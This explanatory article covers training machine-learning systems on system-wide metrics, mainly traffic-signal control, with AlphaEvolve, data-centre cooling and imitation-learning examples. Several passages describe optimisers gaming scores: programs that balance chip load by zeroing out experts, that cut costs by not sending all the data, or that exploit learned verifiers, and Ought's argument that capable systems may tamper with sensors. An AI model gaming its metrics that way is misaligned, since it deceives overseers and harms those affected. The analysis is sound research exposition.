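# Specifying system-wide performance metrics as training targets for machine learning

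## What it means to train a system on a system-wide metric

A system-wide metric is a number that measures the performance of a whole system, such as the mean travel time of all vehicles in a city. Developers can train a machine-learning system directly on such a metric by letting the training procedure search for decisions that improve it, without specifying what those decisions should be. The usual alternatives are to train the system to copy what people already do, or to score each part of it on its own results.

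Take a city that wants shorter journeys and has several hundred traffic lights. That is an ordinary size. The City of Toronto put about 75 junctions on SCOOT, a program that continuously adjusts signal timings, in 1992, and over time extended it to about 400. The City of Calgary's *Traffic signal management* page counts 1,300 signals, all connected to one centre where engineers monitor and control them. Suppose the city wants a learned controller for its lights. It could train one in three ways:

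- Copy the operators. The city records the traffic and what its engineers did about it, and trains the controller to make the same choices.
- Reward each light for its own junction, for example for keeping the queues there short.
- Reward all the lights for the travel time of the whole city.

Any of these can produce a working controller. They differ in what counts as success during training.

### The vocabulary, at one junction

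The controller behind each traffic light is an agent, one of the decision-makers in the system. Every few seconds it receives some facts about the traffic and picks an action. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio*, simulated 196 signals on a Manhattan street grid. Each signal had a set of phases, and a phase is a group of movements that can safely have green together, such as north–south traffic going straight on. The controller received its current green phase, whether that phase had lasted its minimum time, and the density and queue on every incoming lane. Its action was to choose the next phase. The rule that turns the facts into an action is called the policy, and it is now usually a neural network.

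A reward is a number an agent receives after it acts. A local reward depends only on what happens around one agent, such as the queue at one junction. A reward can also be based on a system-wide metric, so that events on the far side of the city affect it.

The training target is the quantity that the training procedure improves. For the controller that copies operators, this is agreement with their recorded choices; for the other two, it is the reward accumulated over time. A study may also report a metric that was not a training target. Braun (2026), in *A Graph-Based Control Interface for Traffic Signals on Heterogeneous Road Networks*, judged controllers by how many vehicles per hour completed their trips across the network, but trained them on a reward for each junction that gave network-wide delay and flow zero weight.

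A proxy is a measurable stand-in for people's actual goal. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives everyday examples, such as measuring test scores when people care about education, or step counts when they care about health. Queue length is likewise a proxy for travel time. Travel time is arguably a proxy too, since the city presumably wants people to get where they are going at a bearable cost, and travel time measures only part of that.

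### Copying decisions or rewarding results

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded decisions. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, each training example pairs what the demonstrator saw with what the demonstrator then did. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) gives the example of a small drone that flew down a forest trail after training on images from cameras worn by a hiker, each labelled with the direction the hiker walked. The method needs no trial flights, because the records already contain the answers. For the city, the answers would be the engineers' choices. The score would measure how often the controller matches those choices and would ignore travel time, so a controller that exactly reproduced a mediocre operator's decisions would get a perfect score.

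The behaviour a system can learn to copy varies from city to city. The City of Toronto restudies signal coordination every five years on major arterial roads and every ten on minor ones, using software that optimises timing plans, so much of the human judgement there goes into plans that run for years. In *How Bengaluru rewired its traffic signals to beat gridlock*, Singh (2025), the city's police commissioner, reports that operators override the automatic system less than 5% of the time, even at peak hours. A controller trained on Bengaluru's logs would therefore mostly copy another controller. Some research on traffic signals uses programs rather than people as the model to imitate. The controller in *Tensor-based Cooperative Control for Large Scale Multi-intersection Traffic Signal* (2019) starts by imitating a simplified rule-based model, and *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement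 Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* (2026) describes a short, readable "student" program that approximates the behaviour of a neural-network "teacher".

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to earn a higher score. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) describes a signal controller that repeatedly observes the traffic, chooses an action such as extending the current phase, and receives a reward based on delay, throughput or queue length. Without being given the correct actions, the training procedure adjusts the policy, typically by a gradient method, to make choices followed by higher rewards more likely. A green light affects queues several minutes later, so the procedure also counts later rewards, usually at a discount. Zhao and Li and Braun both train in SUMO, a traffic simulator, where bad choices don't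 delay real drivers.

Today's language models go through both imitation learning and reinforcement learning. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Helen Toner describes next-word prediction as a type of imitation learning, because it pushes a model towards the patterns in largely human-written text. The later stage that produces reasoning models is reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a problem to solve.

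A city that chooses reinforcement learning must still decide how much of the road network each light's reward should cover. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which simulates seven junctions along North Avenue in Atlanta, uses a narrow reward. Each light loses points for the delay of every vehicle on its own approaches, excluding delay from earlier junctions. Traffic on the main road arrives with delay from several junctions, and counting it again would put the side streets at a disadvantage. But the reward also doesn't depend on where a vehicle goes next. Braun calls this type of reward a "local surrogate" and points out that a junction can clear its queue by sending vehicles into a stretch of road that is already full, which economists would call an external cost.

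In the widest design, every traffic light receives the same system-wide score, called a team reward. *HONEST-CAV* (2026) uses a team reward that averages the local rewards at all the junctions, which are based on vehicles passed and queue lengths. This reward covers the whole network but doesn't measure anyone's journey, so how widely a reward reaches and what it measures are separate choices. *A Semi-Centralized Training Decentralized Execution Architecture for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaali, Yazdani and Abdoos, 2025) uses an intermediate design. It divides a network into regions of closely linked junctions and gives each light a weighted mix of a local and a regional reward, with weights set by experiment.

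Ajeya Cotra, in *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, sorts training signals by whether they are based on what a human would do, what a human would approve of, or what would actually work. Copying the operators is the first kind. Local and city-wide rewards are both the third kind, and differ only in whose results they count. The city could also have used the second kind, by asking its engineers to rate the controller's proposed timing plans. Cotra expects training on approval to take a system further than imitation, since people can often recognise good performance that they could not achieve themselves, and expects training on real results to take it further still.

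### Stating a goal, measuring it, improving on it

Training a system on a system-wide metric such as travel time depends on three conditions, each of which can fail separately: somebody must be able to state the goal, somebody must be able to measure it, and a learner must be able to improve on it.

Even a goal as simple as minimizing the mean travel time of all vehicles involves a choice about whose delay counts. Vivacity's *Embracing machine learning to keep us all moving* (2019), a post by a company that makes traffic sensors, describes a light that turns red on a bus with 50 passengers to give green to a car with one occupant. A mean over vehicles treats ten seconds of delay to either one as equal, while a mean over people gives the bus fifty times the weight. Neither mean includes pedestrians unless somebody adds them, and researchers seldom do. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control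 for Equity* (2026) reviewed 44 studies and found 2 whose reward also took account of travellers such as pedestrians. Vivacity argues that policy makers should set the objective, for instance by choosing between smooth flow and low emissions near schools. They are the right people to make that choice, though they may not agree on it.

Measuring the metric is harder, because a journey's travel time is known only once the journey is over, and by then the vehicle may have passed a dozen lights. Rezaali and colleagues note that in traffic control generally, average travel time is the usual goal, but a controller cannot observe it when choosing an action, and it is hard to trace to a single action. Designers therefore use quantities that sensors can measure immediately. *CoordLight* (2026) lists those used in earlier work, including queue length, waiting time, speed, number of stops and pressure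 (roughly, the imbalance between incoming and outgoing traffic).

A simulator removes much of the difficulty because it tracks every vehicle, but the metric still needs careful definition. A mean over completed trips leaves out vehicles that are still stuck when the simulation ends, which are probably the worst cases. Braun guards against this by also reporting the share of trips completed and the waiting time per metre of road. On real streets, the data may be missing. Vivacity found in late 2015 that the data its planned algorithms needed did not exist, so it built its own sensors. Outside traffic, data can be much harder to get. Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, points to tasks such as predicting the long-term consequences of vaccines, where people can say what a good result would be but gathering outcome data ranges from expensive to impossible.

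A goal that can be measured reliably can still be hard to train on. Jason Wei writes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that "virtually anything that can be measured can be optimized", but his "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task depends on how easily one can check a solution. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Travel time meets these criteria fairly well in simulation but less well on real streets, where a city can try only one controller at a time on a given street and needs a day to collect a day's evidence.

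Zhao and Li's Manhattan experiment shows that a good measure can fail as a training signal. Their system-wide score was the sum of 196 local rewards, each combining speed, queue, waiting time and pressure. When they trained every light on that sum, the lights barely learned. The average queue ended at 15.6, compared with 6.5 to 6.8 for lights trained on the reward of their own junction or a small neighbourhood. The average waiting time was 969 seconds, compared with 259 to 298. The lights trained on local rewards also scored higher on the system-wide sum, at about 1,650 to 1,660 compared with 1,068.

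Zhao and Li attribute the failure to noise. One light's choice changes the total slightly, but 195 other lights change it at the same time, so the total carries little information about whether that one choice was good. Working out how much each action contributed to a shared result is called credit assignment. Wei's five properties do not address this problem because they concern how well one can score a complete solution, and that score was fine here. The experiment does not prove that city-wide rewards fail in general, since it used one family of algorithms, three random seeds per setting, and a shared score that was not travel time itself. It does show that whether a learner can improve on a goal depends on the training method as well as the goal.

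### What the metric leaves to the learner

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. A system-wide metric matters to alignment because it replaces some human judgement. Cotra contrasts ordinary programming, where the programmer must understand in detail how to do a task, with machine learning, where it is enough to define a space of possible programs and a score for choosing among them. The city therefore no longer has to know how to run its lights well, but nobody has reviewed the method that training finds, and any concern missing from the score has no influence on that method.

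Suppose a controller holds three cars at a side street for an extra twenty minutes, which saves each of two hundred drivers on the main road twenty seconds. The side street loses 60 vehicle-minutes and the main road saves about 67, so the city's mean travel time improves. An operator who did this would soon get complaints, and most would never try it. A controller trained to copy operators learns some of that restraint from their records, but one trained on mean travel time does not unless somebody adds a penalty for long waits.

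*GuideLight* (2024) reports a real case in which the reward omitted a requirement. Its industrial users needed the length of the signal cycle to have a consistent relation to traffic flow, and training on the reward alone did not satisfactorily produce one. *GuideLight* therefore reintroduced imitation of established signal-timing methods alongside the reward.

Engineers can also specify part of the method themselves. In Braun's system, ordinary code works out which phases are legal at each junction, enforces a minimum green time and inserts the yellow light. The neural network only scores the traffic movements, so within the simulator's conflict rules no reward, however badly chosen, could lead it to give green to two conflicting streams. This works because someone can list every permissible action. The junctions in that study had between 2 and 12 phases each. A system that writes software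 or advises on business decisions has no such list, so its behaviour depends much more on the reward.

Cotra notes that training on real results could find strategies that unaided humans would neither think of nor recognise as good. This makes the approach attractive, but it also means that a gap in the metric may go unnoticed. Ought takes this worry furthest, arguing that developers cannot write down an objective such as avoiding side effects that people would dislike if they understood them, so they will train on proxies instead. Sufficiently capable systems will then, Ought argues, eventually raise those proxies by whatever means is easiest, including tampering with the sensors. A traffic light that chooses among a dozen phases has little opportunity to raise its score in such ways, so traffic experiments can test how learners respond to local and system-wide scores but bear only indirectly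 on Ought's prediction.

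## How scoring results can replace instructions

Reinforcement learning can improve a traffic light's policy even if it receives only a numerical score after each attempt. A short derivation shows why it doesn't need to be told the right action or given a formula for the score.

### Making high-scoring actions more likely

The policy gives each available action a probability. Adjustable parameters, written θ, set those probabilities, and in a neural network the parameters are the connection weights. Let π(a) be the probability of action a, and let G be the return, meaning the total score that follows. The objective is

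J(θ) = E[G]

where E stands for the average over many runs with the parameters held at θ. To raise J, the procedure needs the gradient ∇J, which gives the change in J for a small increase in each parameter.

G depends on the traffic, and nobody has a formula for that. But the parameters affect G only through the choice of action. For a single choice, J is the sum over all actions of π(a) times the average return after a, and only the π(a) part changes with θ. Since ∇π equals π∇log π, the gradient of that sum is itself an average:

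∇J(θ) = E[G ∇log π(a)]

The policy gradient method uses trial runs to estimate how to change the policy's parameters, θ, to increase the average return. It runs the policy repeatedly, multiplies each return by the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken with respect to θ, averages the products, and moves θ a small step in that direction.

A real controller makes thousands of choices in a row, so the probability of a whole run is a product of the policy's probabilities and the probabilities that traffic responded as it did. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the traffic's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't contain θ. The designer therefore needs only the recorded returns and the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities, which software computes automatically. The designer does not need to know the best timing plan or have a formula for how signals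 produce delay.

Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that dynamic programming, the older alternative, requires the probabilities of moving between states and the reward function, while reinforcement learning works from sampled outcomes. That helps where a simulator is easier to build than an explicit model. But where exact dynamic programming is feasible, it generally matches or beats the sampled methods in Rawat's simulations.

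For example, a traffic light can give either a long green, with a mean delay of 40 seconds, or a short green, with a mean delay of 30 seconds. The return is minus the delay, so higher is better. A single parameter, θ, sets the probability of the long green through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−θ). θ starts at 0, which makes both options equally likely.

| Choice | Probability | Return G | ∇log π | Product |
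|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long green | 0.5 | −40 | +0.5 | −20 |
| Short green | 0.5 | −30 | −0.5 | +15 |

The average product is 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 15 = −2.5. A step of 0.1 times the gradient moves θ to −0.25, and the probability of the long green falls to about 0.44. Ten such steps lower it to about 0.13 and cut the expected delay from 35 seconds to about 31.3.

A single product can move θ in the wrong direction even though the average is correct. A trial of the short green gives +15, which raises θ and makes the short green *less* likely, although it is the better option. Every return here is negative, so each trial lowers the probability of the action just taken, and the long green loses out only because its trials lower its probability more. Practitioners usually fix this by subtracting a baseline from the return, such as the average return of −35. The long green then scores −5 and the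 short green +5, and both products are −2.5. The baseline doesn't bias the estimate, because the average of ∇log π is always zero. A "high" score in this method therefore usually means a score above what the policy normally gets.

### Proposing programs and keeping the best

A score can also guide a search that uses no gradient. In Cotra's example, someone who plays noughts and crosses badly could list every possible strategy, play them all against each other and keep the one that wins most often. They would need to know which moves are legal, but not how to win. For larger problems the list is far too long, so practical methods start from one candidate, try small changes and keep those that help.

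Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system in which large language models propose the changes. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts open to change, and writes a function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. The system then repeats five steps:

1. Draw a parent program and several other earlier programs from a database.
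2. Put them in a prompt, usually with their scores.
3. Ask a language model for an edit to the parent.
4. Run the edited program and score it.
5. Store the result in the database if it looks promising.

The database keeps a varied set of programs as well as the top scorer, since a weaker program may contain an idea that becomes useful later. The search also benefits from building on earlier improvements. When Novikov and colleagues gave the language model the same initial program every time, the search did worse on both mathematical problems they tested.

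They also applied AlphaEvolve to scheduling in Google's data centres, where the cluster manager, Borg, assigns each incoming job to a machine. If a machine runs out of memory while it still has idle processors, those processors are stranded because no further job fits. To reduce stranded capacity, AlphaEvolve evolved a function that ranks the machines able to take a job. A simulator scored each version on historical snapshots of workloads and capacity across the fleet.

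The winning function fits in seven lines of code. For each machine, it computes the share of the free processors and the share of the free memory that the job would take. It penalises large shares and especially unequal ones. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. On a machine with 10 processors and 40 GB free, it would take a fifth of each, for a score of −2.4. On a machine with 4 processors and 80 GB free, it would take half the processors and a tenth of the memory, for a score of −5.8. The job goes to the first machine, which has the higher score and would keep its free processors and memory in the same proportion.

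Google tested the function on recent data that the search had not used, then installed it across the whole fleet, where it recovers 0.7% of computing capacity on average. It had run in production for over a year when Google DeepMind published its public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Novikov and colleagues preferred the function to a deep reinforcement learning approach because it performed better and engineers could read it, debug it and predict its behavior.

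The search started from the scheduling function Google already used, and the language models had learned from a great deal of human writing about algorithms. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, tried three such open-source systems on ten problems in computer systems. A search for a way to spread work across chips arrived at Hamilton's method, an 18th-century rule for dividing seats in the US Congress between states. The best program for that problem ran 13 times faster than the previous best. On another problem, scheduling database transactions as they arrive, the search only matched the published method, which the language model had probably seen in training. On a third, reducing the cost of moving data between clouds, it found no improvement. So in this kind of search, the score replaces instructions about which idea to use, but the ideas come largely from people.

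Google now uses AlphaEvolve routinely. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists work on Google's next generation of AI chips and a 20% cut in the excess data written by Spanner, its distributed database. The logistics company FM Logistic used the system to improve its routing by 10.4%, which saves over 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*).

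### Cooling data centres

The best-known earlier case of improving a facility against a metric is also from Google's data centres. The post *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%* (Google, 2016) reports savings of up to that figure, using a system that made recommendations for operators to carry out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system's successor, which controlled the cooling directly.

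Every five minutes, this system took readings from thousands of sensors, and its neural networks predicted how much energy different combinations of actions would use. It discarded actions whose predicted effects were uncertain and chose the combination with the lowest predicted consumption that met the safety constraints. Unlike the policy gradient, this method needed a model of the plant, but the networks learned that model from data, and no engineer wrote down a cooling strategy. Some of the resulting strategies were new to the operators. The system spread the load over more equipment than they would have used, and in winter it took advantage of the weather to produce colder water than usual.

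Over nine months, the improvement over the plant's historical performance grew from 12% to around 30%. Gamble and Gao measured it in kilowatts per ton of cooling. This measures the plant's efficiency, so the improvement matches the reduction in the energy bill only if the amount of cooling stays about the same.

Lazic and colleagues criticised the 40% figure in 2018 for lacking peer review and reproducibility, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026). The same paper cites Zhan and colleagues, who in 2025 reported energy savings of 14–21% in a working data centre using offline reinforcement learning, which trains on existing records instead of fresh trials. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that early learned controllers reduced costs by low double-digit percentages compared with settings chosen by hand.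 It also criticises the common practice of reporting how well a model forecasts without calculating how much energy the forecasts save.

Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (August 2026) warns that the industry's double-digit savings figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would save. That seems right, if only because a percentage saving depends on how well the plant ran beforehand. Some companies are still at the trial stage. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* describes a proof of concept starting in July 2026. Learned cooling control probably saves energy in many facilities, but a 40% saving is a poor basis for planning.

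### When a score is enough to learn from

The need for a measurable result rules out some tasks. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments, because AlphaEvolve has to score thousands of programs automatically. When no direct test exists, developers sometimes train another model to score candidates. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, ranks such learned verifiers below tests that run the candidate. Since the verifier is a model, it can make mistakes that a candidate can exploit to score well.

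Trials must also be quick and inexpensive, or a simulator must stand in for them. Most of the searches by Cheng and colleagues took a few hours and cost no more than a few tens of dollars, because a simulator scored every candidate. *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026) points out that when a system learns directly on a cooling plant, every poor setting wastes energy and may leave rooms too hot. In the paper's simulated tests, one training episode covers a full year of a building's operation, and no operator could run thousands of those on real equipment.

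A method developed in a simulator can fit the test cases and fail elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues saw this with a scheduler for cheap cloud machines that the provider may withdraw at any time. When they evolved it on a single pattern of availability, it did worse on other patterns. Using more varied test cases reduced the problem.

The learner also has to try a good action occasionally. If the light in the example had started with a 99% probability of choosing the long green, its gradient would have been about −0.1 instead of −2.5, and the first step would have been about 25 times smaller. If it never tried the short green, more trials would not reveal the 30-second delay. Rawat warns that reinforcement learning can settle on an inferior policy without any sign that it has done so.

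Designers have several ways to make weak attempts useful. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing itself, always had an opponent of its own strength, so even its earliest versions won some games. Cheng and colleagues recommend giving a failed program a low score instead of a zero, so that the search can still build on its ideas. One of their candidates exceeded a 600-second time limit, but after a repair it finished in 2.6 seconds and became the best program of that run.

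Long delays between an action and its score also make learning harder. Suppose the light makes 100 independent choices between its two greens and then receives only the total delay as its score. Any one choice changes the total by 10 seconds, while the other 99 make it vary by about 50 seconds (one standard deviation) from run to run. The average product still points in the right direction, but the procedure needs many more runs to estimate it. Much the same arithmetic applies when many lights share one score. This difficulty is one reason some developers of language models reward individual steps of a solution as well as the final answer.

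A single total may not be the best feedback. For the cloud-machine scheduler, Cheng and colleagues compared three levels of detail in the feedback given to the language model. The search cut costs by 7.7% when the model received only the overall cost, by 13.0% when it also received the five worst cases, and by 10.2% when it received a full breakdown of every case. They attributed the smaller reduction with the full breakdown to overfitting, meaning the search tailored its program too closely to the test cases.

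### Why checking can be easier than producing

Recognising a good result can be much easier than producing one, as with a geometric problem that Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, the previous best arrangement had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. A laptop can check almost at once that each sphere touches the central one and that none of the 175,528 pairs overlap. The check does not settle whether 594 is possible, but it is often easy to confirm that one result beats another even when nobody knows how far either is from the best.

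Computer-checked proof extends this to mathematical reasoning. In a language such as Lean, a proof is a series of steps, and a small program checks that each follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. If a proof has 50 steps, with ten possible moves at each, its author has to search among 10^50 possible sequences, while the program makes only 50 checks. The program needs no mathematical insight, and it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine wrote the proof.

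Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026), in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, combine such checking with a search guided by a score. Teams of AI agents looked for more efficient quantum algorithms for problems in fusion energy and chemistry. According to Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026), the agents made the algorithms up to 290 times more efficient and used Lean to prove them correct. The proofs matter because the easiest way to make an algorithm more efficient is to change it so that it no longer solves the problem.

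Checking a solution isn't always easier than producing one. Cheng and colleagues give the example of rewriting a database query to run faster, where no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary queries always return the same answer. A proof checker also confirms only the statement it is given, so a valid proof doesn't show that a solution meets a requirement the statement omits.

### What a score leaves out

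Training can change an effect that the score omits, pushing it in whichever direction goes with higher returns.

Cheng and colleagues repeatedly found programs that scored well without doing the task as intended. In one task, the search was meant to find a program that spread work evenly across the chips running an AI model made up of many sub-networks, called experts. One program balanced the work very well by giving 97% of the experts zero weight, so the researchers added a rule that every expert must have at least one copy running. In another task, sending data between clouds, some programs cut the cost by 90% by not sending all the data.

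Even specialists rarely list every requirement in advance. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints that their original specifications had left out, largely by looking at what the system produced. That works when the faults are visible in the output, as missing data is, and when the experts can rerun the search before anyone depends on the result.

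Suppose the short green, which averages 30 seconds of delay, leaves one pedestrian stranded halfway across the road in every second cycle. The gradient is still −2.5, so training still makes the short green more common. If the designer adds a penalty equivalent to 30 seconds of delay for each stranded pedestrian, the short green's average delay, including the penalty, rises to 45 seconds, compared with 40 for the long green. The gradient becomes +1.25, and training makes the long green more common. To add this penalty, the designer has to anticipate that pedestrians could be stranded and decide how much delay each one should count for.

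## What copying human decisions can and cannot achieve

Imitation learning starts from records of what people did. Let s be the situation in a record and a the action that the person took. Training searches for the policy that maximises

Σ log π(a | s)

which is the sum, over all the records, of the log-probability that the policy gives to the recorded action. Zheng, Liu and colleagues, in *Learning to Simulate Vehicle Trajectories from Demonstrations*, state the same objective for whole journeys: they look for the driving policy most likely to produce the trajectories of the recorded vehicles. The terms for how the traffic responds drop out, as they did in the policy gradient.

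This sum does not include any measure of the system's performance. In the earlier traffic-light example, the mean delay was 40 seconds with the long green and 30 seconds with the short green. Suppose the light's operators chose the long green in 70 of 100 recorded cases. The sum is largest when the policy gives the long green a probability of 0.7, which produces a mean delay of 37 seconds. Training would still arrive at 0.7 if the long green's mean delay were 400 seconds.

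Copying human decisions is the right objective when the goal is to reproduce human behavior. Zheng and colleagues were building a traffic simulator, so their simulated drivers should brake late if real drivers do. Copying becomes a problem when a city copies decisions in the hope of improving traffic.

### How small errors compound

A policy trained to copy human decisions learns only from situations that its demonstrators reached. If a driving policy drifts half a metre further left than any recorded driver, it has no example of steering back from there. Its next choice is therefore partly a guess, and a poor guess takes the car even further from the situations in the data.

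A policy's mistakes add up quickly if it can't recover from them. Suppose it makes 100 decisions in a row, with a 1% chance of a mistake at each. If it recovers from every mistake immediately, it makes one bad decision per run on average. If every decision after the first mistake is also bad, the average is about 37.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes policies copied from driving logs as brittle because the logs cover few situations outside normal human driving. Zheng and colleagues also found plain copying unreliable. On a network of 16 junctions in Hangzhou, the copied vehicles had a root-mean-square position error of 485 metres, compared with 286 metres for a conventional car-following formula. On recorded traffic in Los Angeles, copying was more accurate than the formula, but both had errors of about a kilometre. They mainly blame the copy's failure to model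 how vehicles affect each other. Their own method runs the copied drivers in the simulator and trains them until a second neural network cannot reliably distinguish their trajectories from the recorded ones. This reduced the Hangzhou error to 158 metres.

Another remedy, DAgger, is to run the copy, record the situations it gets into, and ask the demonstrator what to do in each. This can largely correct the drift. But the target is still the demonstrator's choice, so even a perfectly trained policy would decide as the demonstrator would.

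### What averaging can gain

A model trained to copy the decisions of many people can do better than any of them. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two are right in another 44.1%, so their majority verdict is right 78.4% of the time.

Even a copy of one person can improve on the original. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg compared 29 clinicians with models of themselves. Each clinician had judged from personality-test scores whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic, and Goldberg fitted a simple linear formula to each clinician's judgements. On average, the clinicians' judgements correlated with the actual diagnoses at 0.28 and the formulas' predictions at 0.31. A formula applies the clinician's own weights the same way to every patient, whereas a tired or distracted clinician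 does not. But the gain was small, and a linear formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves reached 0.46.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found a much larger gain in chess. They trained each language model to predict the next move in online games by players below a certain rating, using only the text of the games and not the rules. A model that exactly reproduces these players' mix of moves can't beat the best of them, because its expected result is the average of theirs. So Zhang and colleagues lowered the "temperature", a setting that shifts probability towards the moves that are already most likely under the model. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always plays the most likely move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players.

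Models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 then played at about 1,500. Most of the improvement came from a few positions in each game, where a weak player might blunder but most weak players would not. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a 1,500 player who makes random errors, while a 1,500 player doesn't resemble a 2,000 player in the same way. They add that the effect removes errors but is not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not.

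In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the conditions for such gains using facts about fictional people and places. They simulated 100 experts who each knew only a fifth of the facts and made random errors about the rest. A language model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer.

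They also describe gains that don't depend on voting. Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, so a model can learn law mostly from people who know something about it. It may also combine a fact that only a lawyer knows with one that only a cryptographer knows, and answer a question that neither could. Imitation can therefore produce a system with more knowledge than any one of its sources, and today's language models are examples.

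### Errors and costs that everybody shares

Averaging removes errors only when they differ from person to person. Abreu and colleagues point out that people outside a field often share misconceptions about it. Suppose each of the three judges is still right 70% of the time, but in a fifth of cases they all make the same mistake. Each must then be right in 87.5% of the remaining cases, and their majority verdict is right about 76.6% of the time overall. Adding more judges from the same profession helps a little, but cannot raise the panel's accuracy above 80%.

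Voting can even make a shared error worse. At the traffic light, copying the operators' choices in the proportions they made them gave a mean delay of 37 seconds. Always making their most common choice, the long green, raised the delay to 40 seconds.

Much the same happens with a harm that nobody takes into account. Sharp braking mostly delays the drivers further back, so drivers have little reason to avoid it, and records of their driving will contain many examples of it.

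Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, studied this on a single-lane circular track 260 metres around, repeating a well-known Japanese experiment in which traffic jams formed without a bottleneck. Their 21 or 22 vehicles started evenly spaced, and there were no junctions, merges or lane changes. The researchers told the drivers, who were university employees, to drive as if in rush-hour traffic and to catch up whenever a gap opened ahead. In each of the three runs, a stop-and-go wave appeared between 55 and 161 seconds after the start.

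The researchers then had one vehicle hold a steady speed close to the average of the traffic, rather than rush to close each gap. It slowed only when it came too near the vehicle ahead. This car covers the same distance in the same time as its neighbours, and the gap in front of it absorbs their stopping and starting. In experiment A, a program held a speed that the researchers set. In B, a trained human driver did the same by watching the speedometer. In C, a program estimated the right speed from the car's own recent motion. The figures below are averages over all the vehicles, and compare the period when the wave first appeared with the best period of control.

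| Experiment | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Heavy braking (events per vehicle per km) | Throughput (vehicles per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: program, speed set from outside | 24.6 → 14.1 | 8.58 → 0.12 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
| B: trained human driver | 21.8 → 17.0 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
| C: program, speed estimated by the car | 29.0 → 20.9 | 9.66 → 2.47 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

The car had to be set to the right speed. When the researchers raised the setting in experiment A from 7.5 to 8 metres per second, the car's target speed was higher than that of the surrounding traffic, and a wave came back.

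A policy trained on the other drivers' records would learn to close gaps, because all of them did. Averaging the records would smooth out individual lapses but keep the gap-closing. Lapses don't seem to be necessary for a wave. In *Control of multi-agent systems*, Piccoli (2023) simulates 22 vehicles on a ring that all obey the same equations, and stop-and-go waves still appear and persist. Experiment B comes close to a direct test of copying the other drivers. When the trained driver went back to driving like everyone else, the wave returned and fuel use rose to 21.6 litres, almost exactly its earlier level.

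These were short runs on one lane, though a later highway test in Nashville used 100 automated vehicles. Stern and colleagues also worded the instructions so that drivers would not smooth out the wave themselves, and ordinary drivers may close gaps less eagerly. The researchers designed the steady driving by hand, so the experiment doesn't test whether training on a system-wide metric would have produced it. A city could copy the trained driver from experiment B and get good results, but only because someone had already worked out what that driver should do.

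### Go and bail

The Go program AlphaGo Zero allows a fairly direct comparison between copying people and training on results. DeepMind trained two networks of the same design. One learned to predict the moves of strong human players, and the other learned only from games against itself, with winning as the score. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports that the first network was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught network overtook it in playing strength within a day of training.

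One likely reason is that the imitation objective weights every recorded move equally, while one or two moves can decide a game, so a network can match people on hundreds of routine moves and still lose. The comparison is complicated, though, because the self-taught network could generate as many games as it needed and used a look-ahead search to improve its choices during training. Go also has an undisputed score and rules that a computer can simulate perfectly.

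In a bail decision, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used New York City records to train a model that predicts which defendants would fail to appear in court if released, the risk that state law told judges to consider. In the version published in 2018, they estimate that using these predictions could reduce crime, which in the New York figures means failing to appear, by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

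Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions, and concluded that judges respond to noise as if it were signal. A model that copies many judges would average away some of that noise, much as Goldberg's formulas did for the clinicians, but it would still misjudge the defendants whom judges as a group misjudge.

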